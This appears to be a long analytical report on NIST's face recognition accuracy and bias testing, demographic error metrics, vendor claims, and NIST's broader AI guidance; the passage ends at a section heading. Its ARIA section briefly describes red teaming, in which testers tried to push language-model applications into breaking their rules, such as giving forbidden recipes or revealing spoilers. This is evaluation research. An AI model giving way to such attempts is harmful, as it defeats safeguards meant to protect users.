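Officials took most of these photos during routine work, so the photos have faults that studio portraits would not. For example, if nobody adjusts a border camera for very tall or short travellers, it photographs them at an angle and the software misses more of their matches. NIST's results include these effects, but only for the cameras that took its photos. An airport with different lighting could have a larger or smaller gap in error rates between groups.

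NIST's tests don't cover several common uses of face recognition. NIST would like to test selfies and scans of driving licences but doesn't have access to suitable data, according to Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification, palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST*. The tests therefore don't cover the checks that banks and apps run when they ask customers to photograph themselves and their licence. They also exclude systems that measure the face in three dimensions, such as Apple's Face ID, according to Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT*. NIST has evaluated video separately, with fixed entry dates in 2024.

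Face recognition works only within what Grother calls a "capture envelope", which includes limits on blur, lighting, resolution and head angle. Outside it, software can miss true matches as well as produce false ones. In one of his examples, a 32-by-24-pixel image gets a high score against a photo of somebody else. Turning the head sideways also raises both error rates. A police force that applies a threshold based on good portraits to poor video stills could therefore get far more false matches than it expects.

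### Why the results carry weight

Because the images are sequestered, developers can't download them and use them to train their software. Training on test images can make software look far more accurate than it is, as Dai and colleagues found. Developers can still learn from each set of results which changes helped, and NIST limits entries partly to slow this tuning, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A company that has entered three times a year since 2017 could have had more than 25 rounds of feedback. But the feedback consists of error rates, not photographs, and the new datasets of 2025 should have made earlier tuning less useful.

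The collections are large enough for NIST to measure very low false match rates, even for fairly small groups. NIST tests all entrants' software on the same images, so buyers can compare products knowing that no company chose easier photos. NIST can also rerun earlier tests if it discovers errors.

Free entry removes the conflict of interest that arises when an auditor depends on the developer for its fee. It also helps unknown companies. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reports that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose sharply in the one-to-many rankings in September 2026.

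NIST doesn't use its benchmarks to certify products or approve them for purchase, according to Grother's slides. The tests have no pass mark for fairness, so NIST never declares a gap between groups small enough. Companies that enter get no special treatment in later government contracts.

Many public and private contracts expect or explicitly require a NIST evaluation, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*. Requiring only that NIST has tested the software is a weak safeguard, because software with terrible results also meets that requirement. The buyer needs to specify the track, the type of photo and the highest error rate it will accept for any group.

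### Prototypes and companies that stay out

The software that NIST tests may differ from what a company sells. Under the participation agreement, an entry must be stable but need not be on sale or in use. NIST (2020) describes the one-to-many entries as prototypes from the research laboratories of mostly commercial suppliers. A company could enter a large, slow model and sell a smaller one that runs on a cheap camera. It could also leave customers on a version several years older than its latest entry.

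Older versions of an algorithm can be much less accurate. In his slides, Grother describes "broad durable gains" in accuracy between 2017 and 2026 and warns buyers about the risk of legacy algorithms. Both algorithms from 2014, for example, failed on a pair of the Lennon photos that the newer ones matched easily.

A buyer can ask for the name and number of the tested entry and for a written guarantee that the product contains the same software. The guarantee is harder to check, because NIST promises not to pass entries to anyone else without the developer's written permission, so the buyer can't simply borrow the tested copy and compare it with the product. Results for an older product may also be hard to find. Under a policy in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), the one-to-one report listed only two algorithms per developer and dropped the others.

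Even when the versions are identical, the customer may choose a different threshold. A shop that lowers it to catch more suspected shoplifters will get more false matches than NIST measured, and the gap between groups may change too.

Companies can also skip the tests, since entry is voluntary. Amazon did not enter its Rekognition service, which some US police had used, in the tests behind NIST's 2019 bias study. Amazon had argued that year that Rekognition was a cloud service that nobody could download to test elsewhere. NIST's format does favour software that a developer can submit as a file. Repackaging a cloud service takes work, and the result may differ from what customers use. But a company that expects embarrassing results can also stay out, and the public can't tell which reason applies. The range of errors in NIST's reports therefore covers only the companies that chose to enter.

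### How sellers cite the results

Sellers heavily advertise good results. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top performance" in the one-to-many test. A year earlier, ROC (2025) called its entry the leading American-made software for border checks and large investigative searches.

Many companies can make such claims at once because NIST publishes so many rankings. In July 2025, Paravision claimed the best overall result of any vendor from the Americas or Europe. It was second at matching mugshots and in the top ten in six of the eight one-to-one scenarios, while another developer, QazSmartVision, led several categories. A company with a good result can claim first place by comparing itself only with vendors from certain regions or only on certain types of photo. The rankings measure accuracy, so a company near the top may still have a large gap between demographic groups.

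Anyone quoting the results is supposed to state that they are not an endorsement by NIST and include the address of the programme's website. A seller can still pick its best category or make claims that its results don't support.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, acted against one such seller in December 2024. IntelliVision had claimed that its face recognition software was among the most accurate on the market and had no racial or gender bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for these claims. Its complaint cited NIST's results for IntelliVision's entries, which were not among the best performers and had error rates that varied with sex and region of birth. Biometric Update reported that the case ended in a consent order, a settlement that restricts what the company can claim about accuracy and bias. The FTC could use these results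 because IntelliVision had entered the tests under its own name, and if it had stayed out, there would have been no NIST results to contradict its claims.

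## What NIST has found about errors by race, sex and age

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Most algorithms made more errors for some groups than for others. Rates of false positives (wrong matches) often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of false negatives (missed matches) usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

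Those algorithms are now at least seven years old, so the exact figures are out of date, but the general pattern remains. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, leading algorithms are very accurate but still generally produce more false positives for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, though some developers have reduced these gaps since 2019.

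### The pattern in 2019

Only the mugshots had race labels. For the other photos, NIST used country of birth, and it limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration so that birthplace would roughly indicate ethnic origin.

| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Region of birth | Highest for West Africans, East Africans and East Asians, slightly lower for South Asians and Central Americans, lowest for East Europeans | In border photos, generally higher for people from Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people |
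| Race, in US mugshots | Highest for American Indians, raised for Black and Asian people | Higher for Asian people and American Indians, lowest for Black people |
| Sex | Two to five times as high for women as for men | Often higher for women, with many exceptions |
| Age | Highest for the oldest adults and youngest children, lowest in middle age | Often higher for younger people, with many exceptions |

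Differences in false negative rates between groups depended on the type of photo. Black people had the lowest rate in mugshots, but people from Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates than others in border photos. Grother and colleagues relate this to image quality, because US police take mugshots with equipment set up to photograph people of all races well, while border officers have less time and worse conditions. When both images were good application photos, false negatives were so rare that the researchers could hardly measure any gap between groups.

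In the mugshots, Black people had more false positives than white people but fewer false negatives. If NIST had counted only false negatives, the software would have appeared to work best for Black people. A single threshold produces this combination when software gives higher similarity scores to pairs of Black faces, whether or not the photos show the same person. A team at the Florida Institute of Technology had already found the same combination with four algorithms. NIST warned that the low false negative rate might have another cause, such as less time between the two photos.

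Grother and colleagues criticize most reports on bias for covering only false negatives. Academic studies often hide differences in false positive rates by setting a separate threshold for each group to make the rates equal, while real systems almost always apply one threshold to everyone. Even NIST's press release defined a demographic differential as a difference in the ability to match two images of the same person, although the main finding was about wrongly matching images of different people.

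Some algorithms from China reversed the pattern for East Asians, giving them low false positive rates that were sometimes below those for white people. This is probably because their developers trained them on more East Asian faces, but NIST had no access to the training data and could only use the developer's location as a clue. The reversal is good evidence that software can tell East Asian faces apart as well as European ones, so the gap in other products was not inevitable. Chinese software isn't necessarily fair to everyone, though. An algorithm that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020, which Grother lists as the most accurate at that time, had low false match rates for Chinese faces but a rate of about 1 in 150 for the worst group on Grother's chart.

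Some one-to-many search algorithms were the other exception. Six developers (Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks) supplied search algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives, or with stable rates across groups. One of NEC's was also the most accurate algorithm in the study on many measures. Search software has an advantage because it can use a face's scores against the whole database. If a woman's photo scores high against hundreds of people, one more high score is weak evidence of a match, so the software can lower it. One-to-one software can't make this adjustment because it has only two photos.

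### What the study left open

NIST measured the gaps but did not try to explain them. Grother and colleagues did not relate errors to skin tone, partly because estimating it would have required another algorithm, which might have been biased too. They also did not retrain any software to see whether the gaps would shrink. The study therefore can't show whether a shortage of African faces in the training data caused the gaps, or some other factor that also varies with birthplace.

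In 2025 NIST gave a more definite explanation, attributing the variation in false positives to developers who neither train on diverse data nor train their algorithms to equalise false positive rates. This fits the results from China, but NIST is still inferring the cause from the algorithms' outputs.

The study also did not cover images from the internet or surveillance video, the way travellers interact with cameras, or the people who review the software's suggestions. It did not define how large a gap is acceptable. According to Grother and colleagues, nobody had formally specified a tolerable gap for any use of biometrics.

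Nearly every algorithm had a far higher false match rate for people from Somalia than for people from neighbouring countries. For one of the most accurate, the rate was about 1% for Somalia and 0.07% for Ethiopia, according to *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, published in February 2020 by the Security Industry Association, a trade body for security companies. The association suspects errors in the country labels or differences in how officials took the photos. That is a fair criticism of the Somali figure, but the gaps between whole regions don't depend on a single country.

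### Reducing the gaps to one number

Results for dozens of groups are hard to compare, so in 2022 NIST published *Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (NISTIR 8429), which covers ways to condense them into summary measures. NIST applies several of these measures to each algorithm in its table of one-to-one results, last updated in March 2025. The false positive measures cover 50 groups, one for each combination of five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes.

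Suppose an algorithm has false match rates of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001 for three groups. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 0.00037. The geometric mean, or cube root of their product, is 0.0001, and it gives equal weight to equal ratios.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst to best | 0.001 ÷ 0.00001 | 100 |
| Worst to geometric mean | 0.001 ÷ 0.0001 | 10 |
| Worst to arithmetic mean | 0.001 ÷ 0.00037 | 2.7 |
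| Average distance from the geometric mean, in powers of ten | (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 | 0.67 |
| Gini coefficient | Half the average gap between pairs of groups ÷ arithmetic mean | 0.89 |

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure how unevenly errors are spread across groups. It is 0 when every group has the same error rate and approaches 1 as the errors concentrate in one group. ISO/IEC 19795-10, an international standard from 2024, requires testers to report it together with the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the geometric mean of the groups' rates.

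A seller could truthfully describe this algorithm's gap as 100 or as 2.7. The lower figure compares the worst group's error rate with the arithmetic mean, which makes large gaps look small because the worst group's own errors raise the mean. With three groups, this ratio can never exceed 3. If the worst group's rate rose tenfold, to 0.01, the ratio would rise only from 2.7 to 2.97, while the ratio to the geometric mean would rise from 10 to 46.

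The worst-to-best ratio depends on the lowest of 50 rates, which may be based on very few errors. It also gets worse if a developer improves the software only for the group that already has the fewest errors. None of the five measures reflects the overall level of error, so multiplying all three rates by ten leaves every result in the table unchanged.

For these reasons, the most useful column for many buyers is the false match rate of the worst group. Paravision, a US developer, used it in June 2024 to compare itself with the top 25 vendors in NIST's table, ranked by how rarely they missed a match. The next best vendor's worst-group rate was more than five times as high as Paravision's, according to Biometric Update's *Paravision emphasizes importance of FMR Max in fight against biometric bias*. Paravision chose the comparison, but it does show that products with similar accuracy can differ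 greatly in their false match rates for the worst-affected group. In 2022, Idemia, a French company, said its algorithm was more than twice as fair as those of its 20 most accurate competitors, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*.

Grother gives rates for an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. NIST had set its threshold to give about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall. In comparisons of people of the same sex, age group and country of birth, the rates were:

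- Nigerian women over 65: 1 in 72
- Kenyan women aged 20 or under: 1 in 200
- Polish men aged 20 to 35: 1 in 16,000

The first rate is about 220 times the last. The overall figure does not show this difference, partly because such closely matched pairs make the test much harder. A US Department of Homeland Security study that Grother and colleagues cite found that matching people by age, sex and race, instead of pairing them at random, raised a leading algorithm's false positive rate about a hundredfold.

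NIST's table has separate measures for false negatives, broken down only by region of birth. A buyer who wants to know whether an algorithm has a higher false negative rate for women than for men has to look in NIST's more detailed reports.

### How a small gap grows in a database search

Because every face in a database adds another chance of a false match, even very low false match rates can cause frequent errors in a search. With N faces, the FPIR is roughly 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, or close to N × FMR when the result is small, as NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* explains. The three groups from the previous example would have these rates:

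| FMR | FPIR, 100 faces | FPIR, 1,000 faces | FPIR, 10,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

With 100 faces, the worst group's error rate is about 95 times the best group's. With 10,000 faces, both groups' error rates are higher, but the ratio falls to about 10 because the worst group's rate can't exceed 100%.

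The number of false alarms also depends on how many people the system searches for. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats, with a false match rate of one in a million. Each search has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false alarm, so the casino can expect five a day. If the rate were 100 times as high for some group, and all the visitors and cheats belonged to that group, the casino could expect about 490 false alarms a day.

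Real databases are mixed, and most false matches involve two people from the same group. NIST's formula for a mixed database adds up the contributions. If FMR(i,j) is the rate at which people from group i falsely match people from group j, and n(j) is the number of people from group j in the database, then

FPIR for group i ≈ FMR(i,1) × n(1) + FMR(i,2) × n(2) + …

NIST gives the example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men and zero between a woman and a man. Multiplying each rate by the number of people of that sex in the database gives the approximate chance that a search for someone who isn't in it returns a false match. That chance is 20% for women (18% by the exact formula) and 0.8% for men, even though women are the minority in the database.

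The makeup of the database can also create a gap between groups when the software has none. Suppose the false match rate is one in a million within each of two groups and zero between them. If the database holds 90,000 people from one group and 10,000 from the other, the FPIR is about 8.6% for the larger group and 1% for the smaller. A police force whose database contains a disproportionate number of Black people could therefore subject innocent Black people to more false matches even if the software had the same false match rate within every group, and testing the software alone would not reveal this.

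The formula fails for a significant minority of search algorithms. Some adjust each score using the other scores from the database, so their false alarm rate hardly rises as the database grows. Others organise the database in advance and compare the new photo with only some of the faces. For both kinds, NIST says testers have to measure demographic gaps by running actual searches.

### Recent results from searches

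NIST's current one-to-many test searches good-quality application photos against border photos of about 350,000 people. It covers men and women from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. NIST sets one threshold for each algorithm so that about 1 in 500 searches for East European women who aren't in the database return a false match. It then applies the same threshold to the other seven groups.

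In June 2026 Grother presented a chart of 38 algorithms in this test. He gave the example of one algorithm, not named in the caption, with a false positive rate of about 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for East European men. (The slide labels the second figure a false match rate, but the chart plots the results of searches.) The example is fairly typical, since 16 of the 38 algorithms had a rate of about 1 in 10 or worse for East Asian women. The best algorithm for this group had a rate of about 1 in 1,600, lower than its rate for East European women.

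The first rate in Grother's example is about 80 times the second, but part of that difference comes from the database. It contains 94,115 East Asian women and 17,188 East European men, so an East Asian woman has 5.5 times as many chances to match someone from her own group as an East European man has. After dividing each rate by the size of the group, the first is about 15 times the second per comparison. NIST publishes these adjusted figures as an "implied" false match rate, and warns that they are likely to be wrong for algorithms that don't follow the formula. A buyer whose database has a different mix of people should not expect a gap of 80 times, or a gap of 15 times per comparison if the software adjusts its scores.

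Differences in error rates between groups vary widely by algorithm. NIST points to one algorithm whose false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times its rate for East European women. At NIST's threshold, that means a false match in roughly 40% of searches using photos of East Asian women. For another algorithm tested on the same photos, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

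False negatives can also differ greatly by age. Grother reports a test in which a February 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, a company that sells face recognition to police, searched a database of 1.6 million people. Ten years after the first photo, the software missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males who had been in their early teens when it was taken. Accuracy was highest for people aged 30 to 60 in the first photo, and among adults the software recognised men more easily than women. Faces change quickly during adolescence, so better training can probably reduce this gap but not remove it. Some other algorithms did much better on the same task.

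### The dispute over what the numbers mean

The Security Industry Association and *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, both presented the 2019 study as largely good news. Both emphasise that the best algorithms had "undetectable" differences between groups. This is true of some search algorithms, and it refutes the claim that face recognition is inherently biased. But the finding covers only false positives in one-to-many search, and only a few of the 99 developers. Most one-to-one algorithms, including some of the accurate ones, had differences between groups.

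The association also argues that large ratios can describe tiny rates. Only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any race or sex in the mugshots, and in one of NIST's examples the rate was 0.1% for Black women, 0.025% for Black men and 0.01% for white men. It adds that many real databases are small, such as the 250 passengers on a flight or two dozen people with access to a building. The search formula makes it possible to check this argument with the association's own numbers, assuming for simplicity that everyone in the database belongs to the same group as the person in the photo:

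| Group | FPIR, 24 people | FPIR, 250 people | FPIR, 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.2% | 2.5% | 63% |
| Black men | 0.6% | 6.1% | 92% |
| Black women | 2.4% | 22% | Over 99.9% |

The argument is fairly strong for a small office. It is weaker for a flight, although most of these errors would never occur because few people try to board a plane they aren't booked on. For a large search, a false match rate below 1% can still be too high. With a watchlist of 10,000, the threshold would be useless for any group, and an operator would have to raise it. The best algorithms would then miss few additional matches, but weaker ones would miss many more.

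The association's position is better supported for police investigations that use no threshold, where Grother and colleagues agree that differences in the software's false positive rate are "immaterial". But they say the outcome then depends on the human reviewer, and cite evidence that reviewers' ability is sometimes poor and that their own race and sex can affect their judgement. The association instead found human review reassuring, and wrote that US police had used the technology for over a decade without a known mistaken arrest, though Grother's slides now include two such arrests.

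The ratios that critics of face recognition often quote can overstate the harm. A hundredfold gap in false matches makes little difference to someone unlocking their own phone, because strangers rarely try to unlock it. The relevant error is a missed match, for which the gaps are smaller and the user can try again. But when a stadium checks tens of thousands of fans against a watchlist, almost none of them are on it, so the extra false matches fall on innocent people, who may be questioned or removed.

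Critics are right that the weaker products deserve attention. In 2019, false negative rates ranged from below 0.5% to above 10% between algorithms. If one group's rate is two and a half times another's, that might mean 0.2% against 0.5% with a good product, but 10% against 25% with a bad one. ITIF notes that the worst entries missed up to 99% of matches, but that NIST accepts anyone's software, including research prototypes that nobody sells. This is a good reason to ignore the very worst results, but it doesn't show that customers use only the best products, and neither can NIST's tests.

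Some critics also argue that NIST's photos are too good to represent real conditions. This is a serious limitation for the findings on false negatives. It is a weaker objection to those on false positives, because false positive rates differ greatly between groups even in excellent portraits. NIST says that poor photos may widen or narrow that gap, depending on the algorithm, and that researchers do not yet fully understand when each happens.

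NIST advises running large numbers of searches on the system a buyer will use, then setting the threshold for whichever group has the most false positives. This protects that group but causes more missed matches for everyone. The buyer also has to know which group that is, and it can change with the algorithm or the database.

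## NIST methods for other AI systems

NIST runs a standing bias test for face recognition but has none for hiring tools, chatbots or benefit systems. For these, it offers voluntary written guidance and has a research programme that has tried out ways of testing language models, the technology behind chatbots. Neither gives buyers error rates for groups such as Black women or people over 65. If a seller says its hiring tool follows NIST guidance on bias, it is describing its own procedures, and NIST may never have seen the tool.

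### Where bias comes from

Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, set out NIST's account of AI bias, also known as Special Publication 1270. In statistics, bias is a systematic distortion, while random errors balance out on average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is biased, but one that reads too high and too low equally often is only imprecise. NIST considers this definition too narrow to cover all the risks of biased AI, and separates three sources:

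- Systemic bias comes from the way institutions work. If a benefits agency has investigated immigrants more often than other people for years, its records will contain more of their mistakes.
- Statistical and computational bias comes from data and calculations. A fraud model trained on few records of disabled claimants may make more errors about them.
- Human bias comes from people's judgement. An official may trust a high fraud score too readily, especially if it confirms a suspicion.

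Tests on stored data mainly detect statistical bias, and systemic bias can make their results misleading. An auditor who checked the fraud model against the agency's own records could find it accurate for immigrants, because the records would contain the same bias. NIST therefore recommended looking beyond training data and software to the social factors that influence how people develop technology. It called the publication a "first step" towards methods for managing bias, and the advice on reducing bias is preliminary.

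### Fairness in the Risk Management Framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide to handling the risks of AI. Its four parts are govern, map, measure and manage. One item, Measure 2.11, calls on organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results.

NIST lets the organisation choose what to measure and decide how large a gap is acceptable. The gym in the earlier example could report that its gate wrongly turned away 2% of each age group, leave out the tenfold gap in false matches, and still have evaluated fairness and documented a result. The framework is more useful to an auditor as a reason to ask for documents, since a company that follows it should have a record of what it measured and for which groups.

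### The ARIA pilot

In a programme called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), NIST studies what happens when people use a language model, as well as how the model answers set questions. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, describe three tests for every application:

1. In model testing, NIST submits scripted prompts to check that the application does what its developer claims.
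2. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules.
3. In field testing, people use the application as they normally would, then fill in a questionnaire.

NIST used harmless tasks as stand-ins for serious risks. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without revealing later episodes, a stand-in for guarding dangerous information. Pathfinder, a travel planning task, represented the risk that a model confidently states falsehoods. Meal Planner represented bias, particularly worse performance for some groups of people. Its script included requests for Fourth of July hamburger and hot dog instructions for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to get recipes containing forbidden ingredients, and field testers planned meals around their own diets.

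Meal Planner is a weak substitute for a test of racial bias. Users state their needs, such as a nut allergy, and the application fails if it ignores them. An application could meet all of these needs and still be racially biased, because bias can occur when nobody mentions race. For example, a chatbot might give worse medical advice to people who write in a particular dialect.

Five organisations entered seven applications in the pilot described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). NIST ran the tests and published the report. NIST runs face recognition software on its own machines, but it reached these applications over the internet, so the pilot's plan required each one to start every session in the same state. The plan also barred participants from advertising their involvement or making claims about their performance, which is stricter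 than the rule for face recognition companies.

### How NIST scored the applications

NIST converted testers' questionnaire answers and experts' annotations of the conversations to a scale from 0 to 10, on which higher numbers mean more risk. It combined the answers within each test, mostly by averaging them, and took the highest of the three test scores as the overall score. NIST (2025) published these examples:

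| Test | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The columns can't show which application is best, because each application had a different task. The meal planner's overall score came entirely from the scripted test, which had eight prompts. If NIST had averaged the three tests, the score would have been 4.2. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) suggests several explanations for the meal planner's better score in field testing. Users may have missed problems that the experts noticed, the model may handle scripted prompts badly, or the script may not resemble real use.

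NIST publishes the scores as a tree, so a reader can trace an overall figure back to individual questions. Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible, told GovCIO Media & Research that a single number is often not enough to describe such complex systems. The tree also shows where users and experts disagreed, which a reader can't see from the overall score. In field testing, users gave the meal planner a risk score of 2.03, while experts gave it 3.56. Users gave the TV application 5.00, and experts gave it 3.58.

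None of these figures measures bias. NIST designed the index to cover ten dimensions, including the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, according to Fenwick & West's *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*. Fairness is one of those seven, but the pilot scored only validity and reliability, roughly whether an application did its job dependably. The published examples don't break results down by race, sex or age.

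The sample was too small for one anyway. Greenberg and colleagues based their scores on ratings by 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and on annotations of 196 sessions. Even if none of the 19 field testers had met a problem, its true rate could have been as high as 15%. Schwartz and colleagues planned to collect demographic information and compare experiences between groups, and expected that future rounds might have several thousand field testers. NIST also had no measure of the scores' uncertainty, which was one reason it did not rank the models.

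ARIA's leader at the time told AFCEA, a defence technology association, that the programme was for research, not oversight or certification. NIST has since written a manual for people planning ARIA-style evaluations, dated September 2026 in NIST's list of publications.

### Testing without a single correct answer

NIST's face recognition tests rely on known right answers, which also exist for some outputs of other AI systems. An auditor can check whether a recipe written by a language model contains nuts, or compare a speech recognition system's transcript with what the speaker said. The auditor can then calculate error rates for each group, much as NIST does for faces. Schwartz and colleagues go too far when they argue that people use language models in so many ways that tests of this kind are "irrelevant" for measuring the models' accuracy.

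Other requests have many good answers. Suppose two people ask a chatbot for advice on a dispute with a landlord, and it tells one to negotiate and the other to sue. Either answer might be reasonable. An auditor can ask experts to rate the advice, but experts also disagree or can't decide. In one set of 741 judgements about whether an ARIA application had broken its rules, the annotators answered "unable to determine" 111 times. If the raters have different standards for different groups, a larger sample won't remove that bias from the result.

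A paired test changes only a sign of the user's race or sex and compares a chatbot's answers, so testers don't need to know the correct answer. The test can show that the chatbot recommends legal action to men more often than to women, but someone still has to decide which group got the better advice.

### What changed after July 2025

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" (DEI) and climate change from the Risk Management Framework. The stated reason was that AI will profoundly affect education, work and the media, so developers should build it with free expression in mind. The White House also wanted the AI that the government buys to reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". Under the plan, agencies would contract only with developers whose advanced language models are "objective and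 free from top-down ideological bias".

On the day the plan came out, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set truth-seeking and ideological neutrality as the two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The order covers what the government buys, so a company can still sell other customers a model that doesn't meet these principles.

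On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. SI stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST now uses in several documents that would once have referred to AI. The announcement's illustration still shows the four parts of the old framework. For bias audits, the item on fairness matters more than the deleted words, because NIST could drop every mention of DEI and still call on companies to measure error rates by race and sex.

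NIST's centre for advanced AI has a different focus. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) when the White House published its plan. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Slides that NIST presented in March 2026 list the centre's tasks under the plan, including evaluations related to national security and tests of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. In November the centre requested comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much a system improves what people can do, including dangerous things. A different part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, ran the ARIA pilot and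 runs the face recognition tests.

### Political bias and unequal treatment

A model is politically biased if its answers favour one party or ideology. It treats groups unequally if people get worse answers or outcomes because of their race, sex or age. A system can have either problem without the other, so passing a test for one doesn't show that it is free of the other. For example, a chatbot could give everyone the same slanted account of tax policy, and a hiring tool with no detectable political bias could still reject qualified women more often than qualified men.

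The two can overlap when a developer tries to reduce a gap between groups. In the executive order, Trump gave the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings, in the images it made. This is a good argument against sacrificing accuracy for diversity, but not against measuring whether face recognition confuses Black women with each other more often than it does white men, since reducing that error makes the software more accurate. Adjusting a hiring tool to equalise selection rates is more contentious, because equal rates can conflict with other definitions of fairness.

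Supporters of the changes can also argue that a federal measurement agency should avoid politically loaded terms, since companies that distrust its guidance won't use it. But companies may take the deletions as a sign that they no longer need to check for discrimination. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for compliance staff published in March, warned against that conclusion, noting that Measure 2.11 was still in the framework and that financial regulators still cared about discriminatory outcomes.

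Ideological neutrality is also hard to test, because people disagree about which answers are neutral. Checking a Chinese model for Communist Party talking points is easier, since an evaluator can compare its answers with the party's published positions. Even a perfect result on this check would not show whether the model works equally well for men and women.

### Guidance on language models in 2026

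NIST published draft advice in 2026 that could improve bias audits, although its main subject is accuracy. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March on voluntary practices for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software can mark. The practices were meant to make benchmark results more valid, transparent and reproducible. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights and civil society groups praised this work and said they hoped to help strengthen and expand it.

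NIST's *New Report* introduced a companion publication on the statistics of benchmarks. An evaluator may want to know how a model would do on all questions of a certain kind, but can test it on only some of them. Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each, and always gets the same 80 right and the same 20 wrong. Its accuracy is 80%, and treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. But the evaluator has only 100 different questions, so the margin should be about 8 points. The same problem occurs in face recognition tests that reuse faces.

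The publication proposes a generalised linear mixed model, a type of regression that can account for differences in difficulty between questions. NIST tested it on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression. An auditor comparing a chatbot's accuracy on questions in two dialects could use the same approach to avoid mistaking the effect of a few unusually hard questions for bias.

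NIST has also started a programme that resembles its face recognition tests more closely than ARIA does. In the AI Technology Evaluation, which Defense One (2026) reported in July, developers can volunteer their models for tests on data the models have not seen, and all models are scored the same way. The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. To report errors by race or sex, NIST would need test data about people, with reliable labels for those groups.

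## Tests with recruited volunteers

NIST's face recognition tests use photos that officials took for other purposes, so NIST has to trust the records that came with them, even though a clerk may have entered the wrong country of birth. If a border camera failed to photograph a traveller, there is no image to test, so the failure doesn't appear in the results. Testers who recruit volunteers can largely avoid both problems. The volunteers consent to the test and state their own race, sex and age, and the testers know who they are. In a scenario test, the volunteers also use real cameras, so the testers can count how often a system fails to get a photo.

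Those failures can create a gap between groups that a test of the matching software alone would not detect. Suppose an airport gate fails to photograph 5% of travellers with dark skin and 1% of those with light skin, then wrongly rejects 2% of the people it does photograph in each group. The software's false non-match rate is 2% for both groups, but the gate turns away 6.9% of the first group and 3.0% of the second, and staff have to check those travellers by hand.

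The main drawback is the small sample size. IDSL, the laboratory that staffs the US government's Maryland Test Facility, told the state's legislators that a scenario test typically needs hundreds of volunteers. That is enough to measure capture failure and missed match rates of a few per cent, but far too few to measure very low false match rates.

Tests can also undercount failures by leaving out participants who quit. The US General Services Administration recruited people across the country to try commercial products that check identity remotely. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) covers only the 3,991 who completed every check. One product wrongly rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than other participants. But some of the people left out of the results had quit for technical reasons. If a product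 kept failing to photograph someone until they quit, that failure would not count against it.

### The Maryland Test Facility

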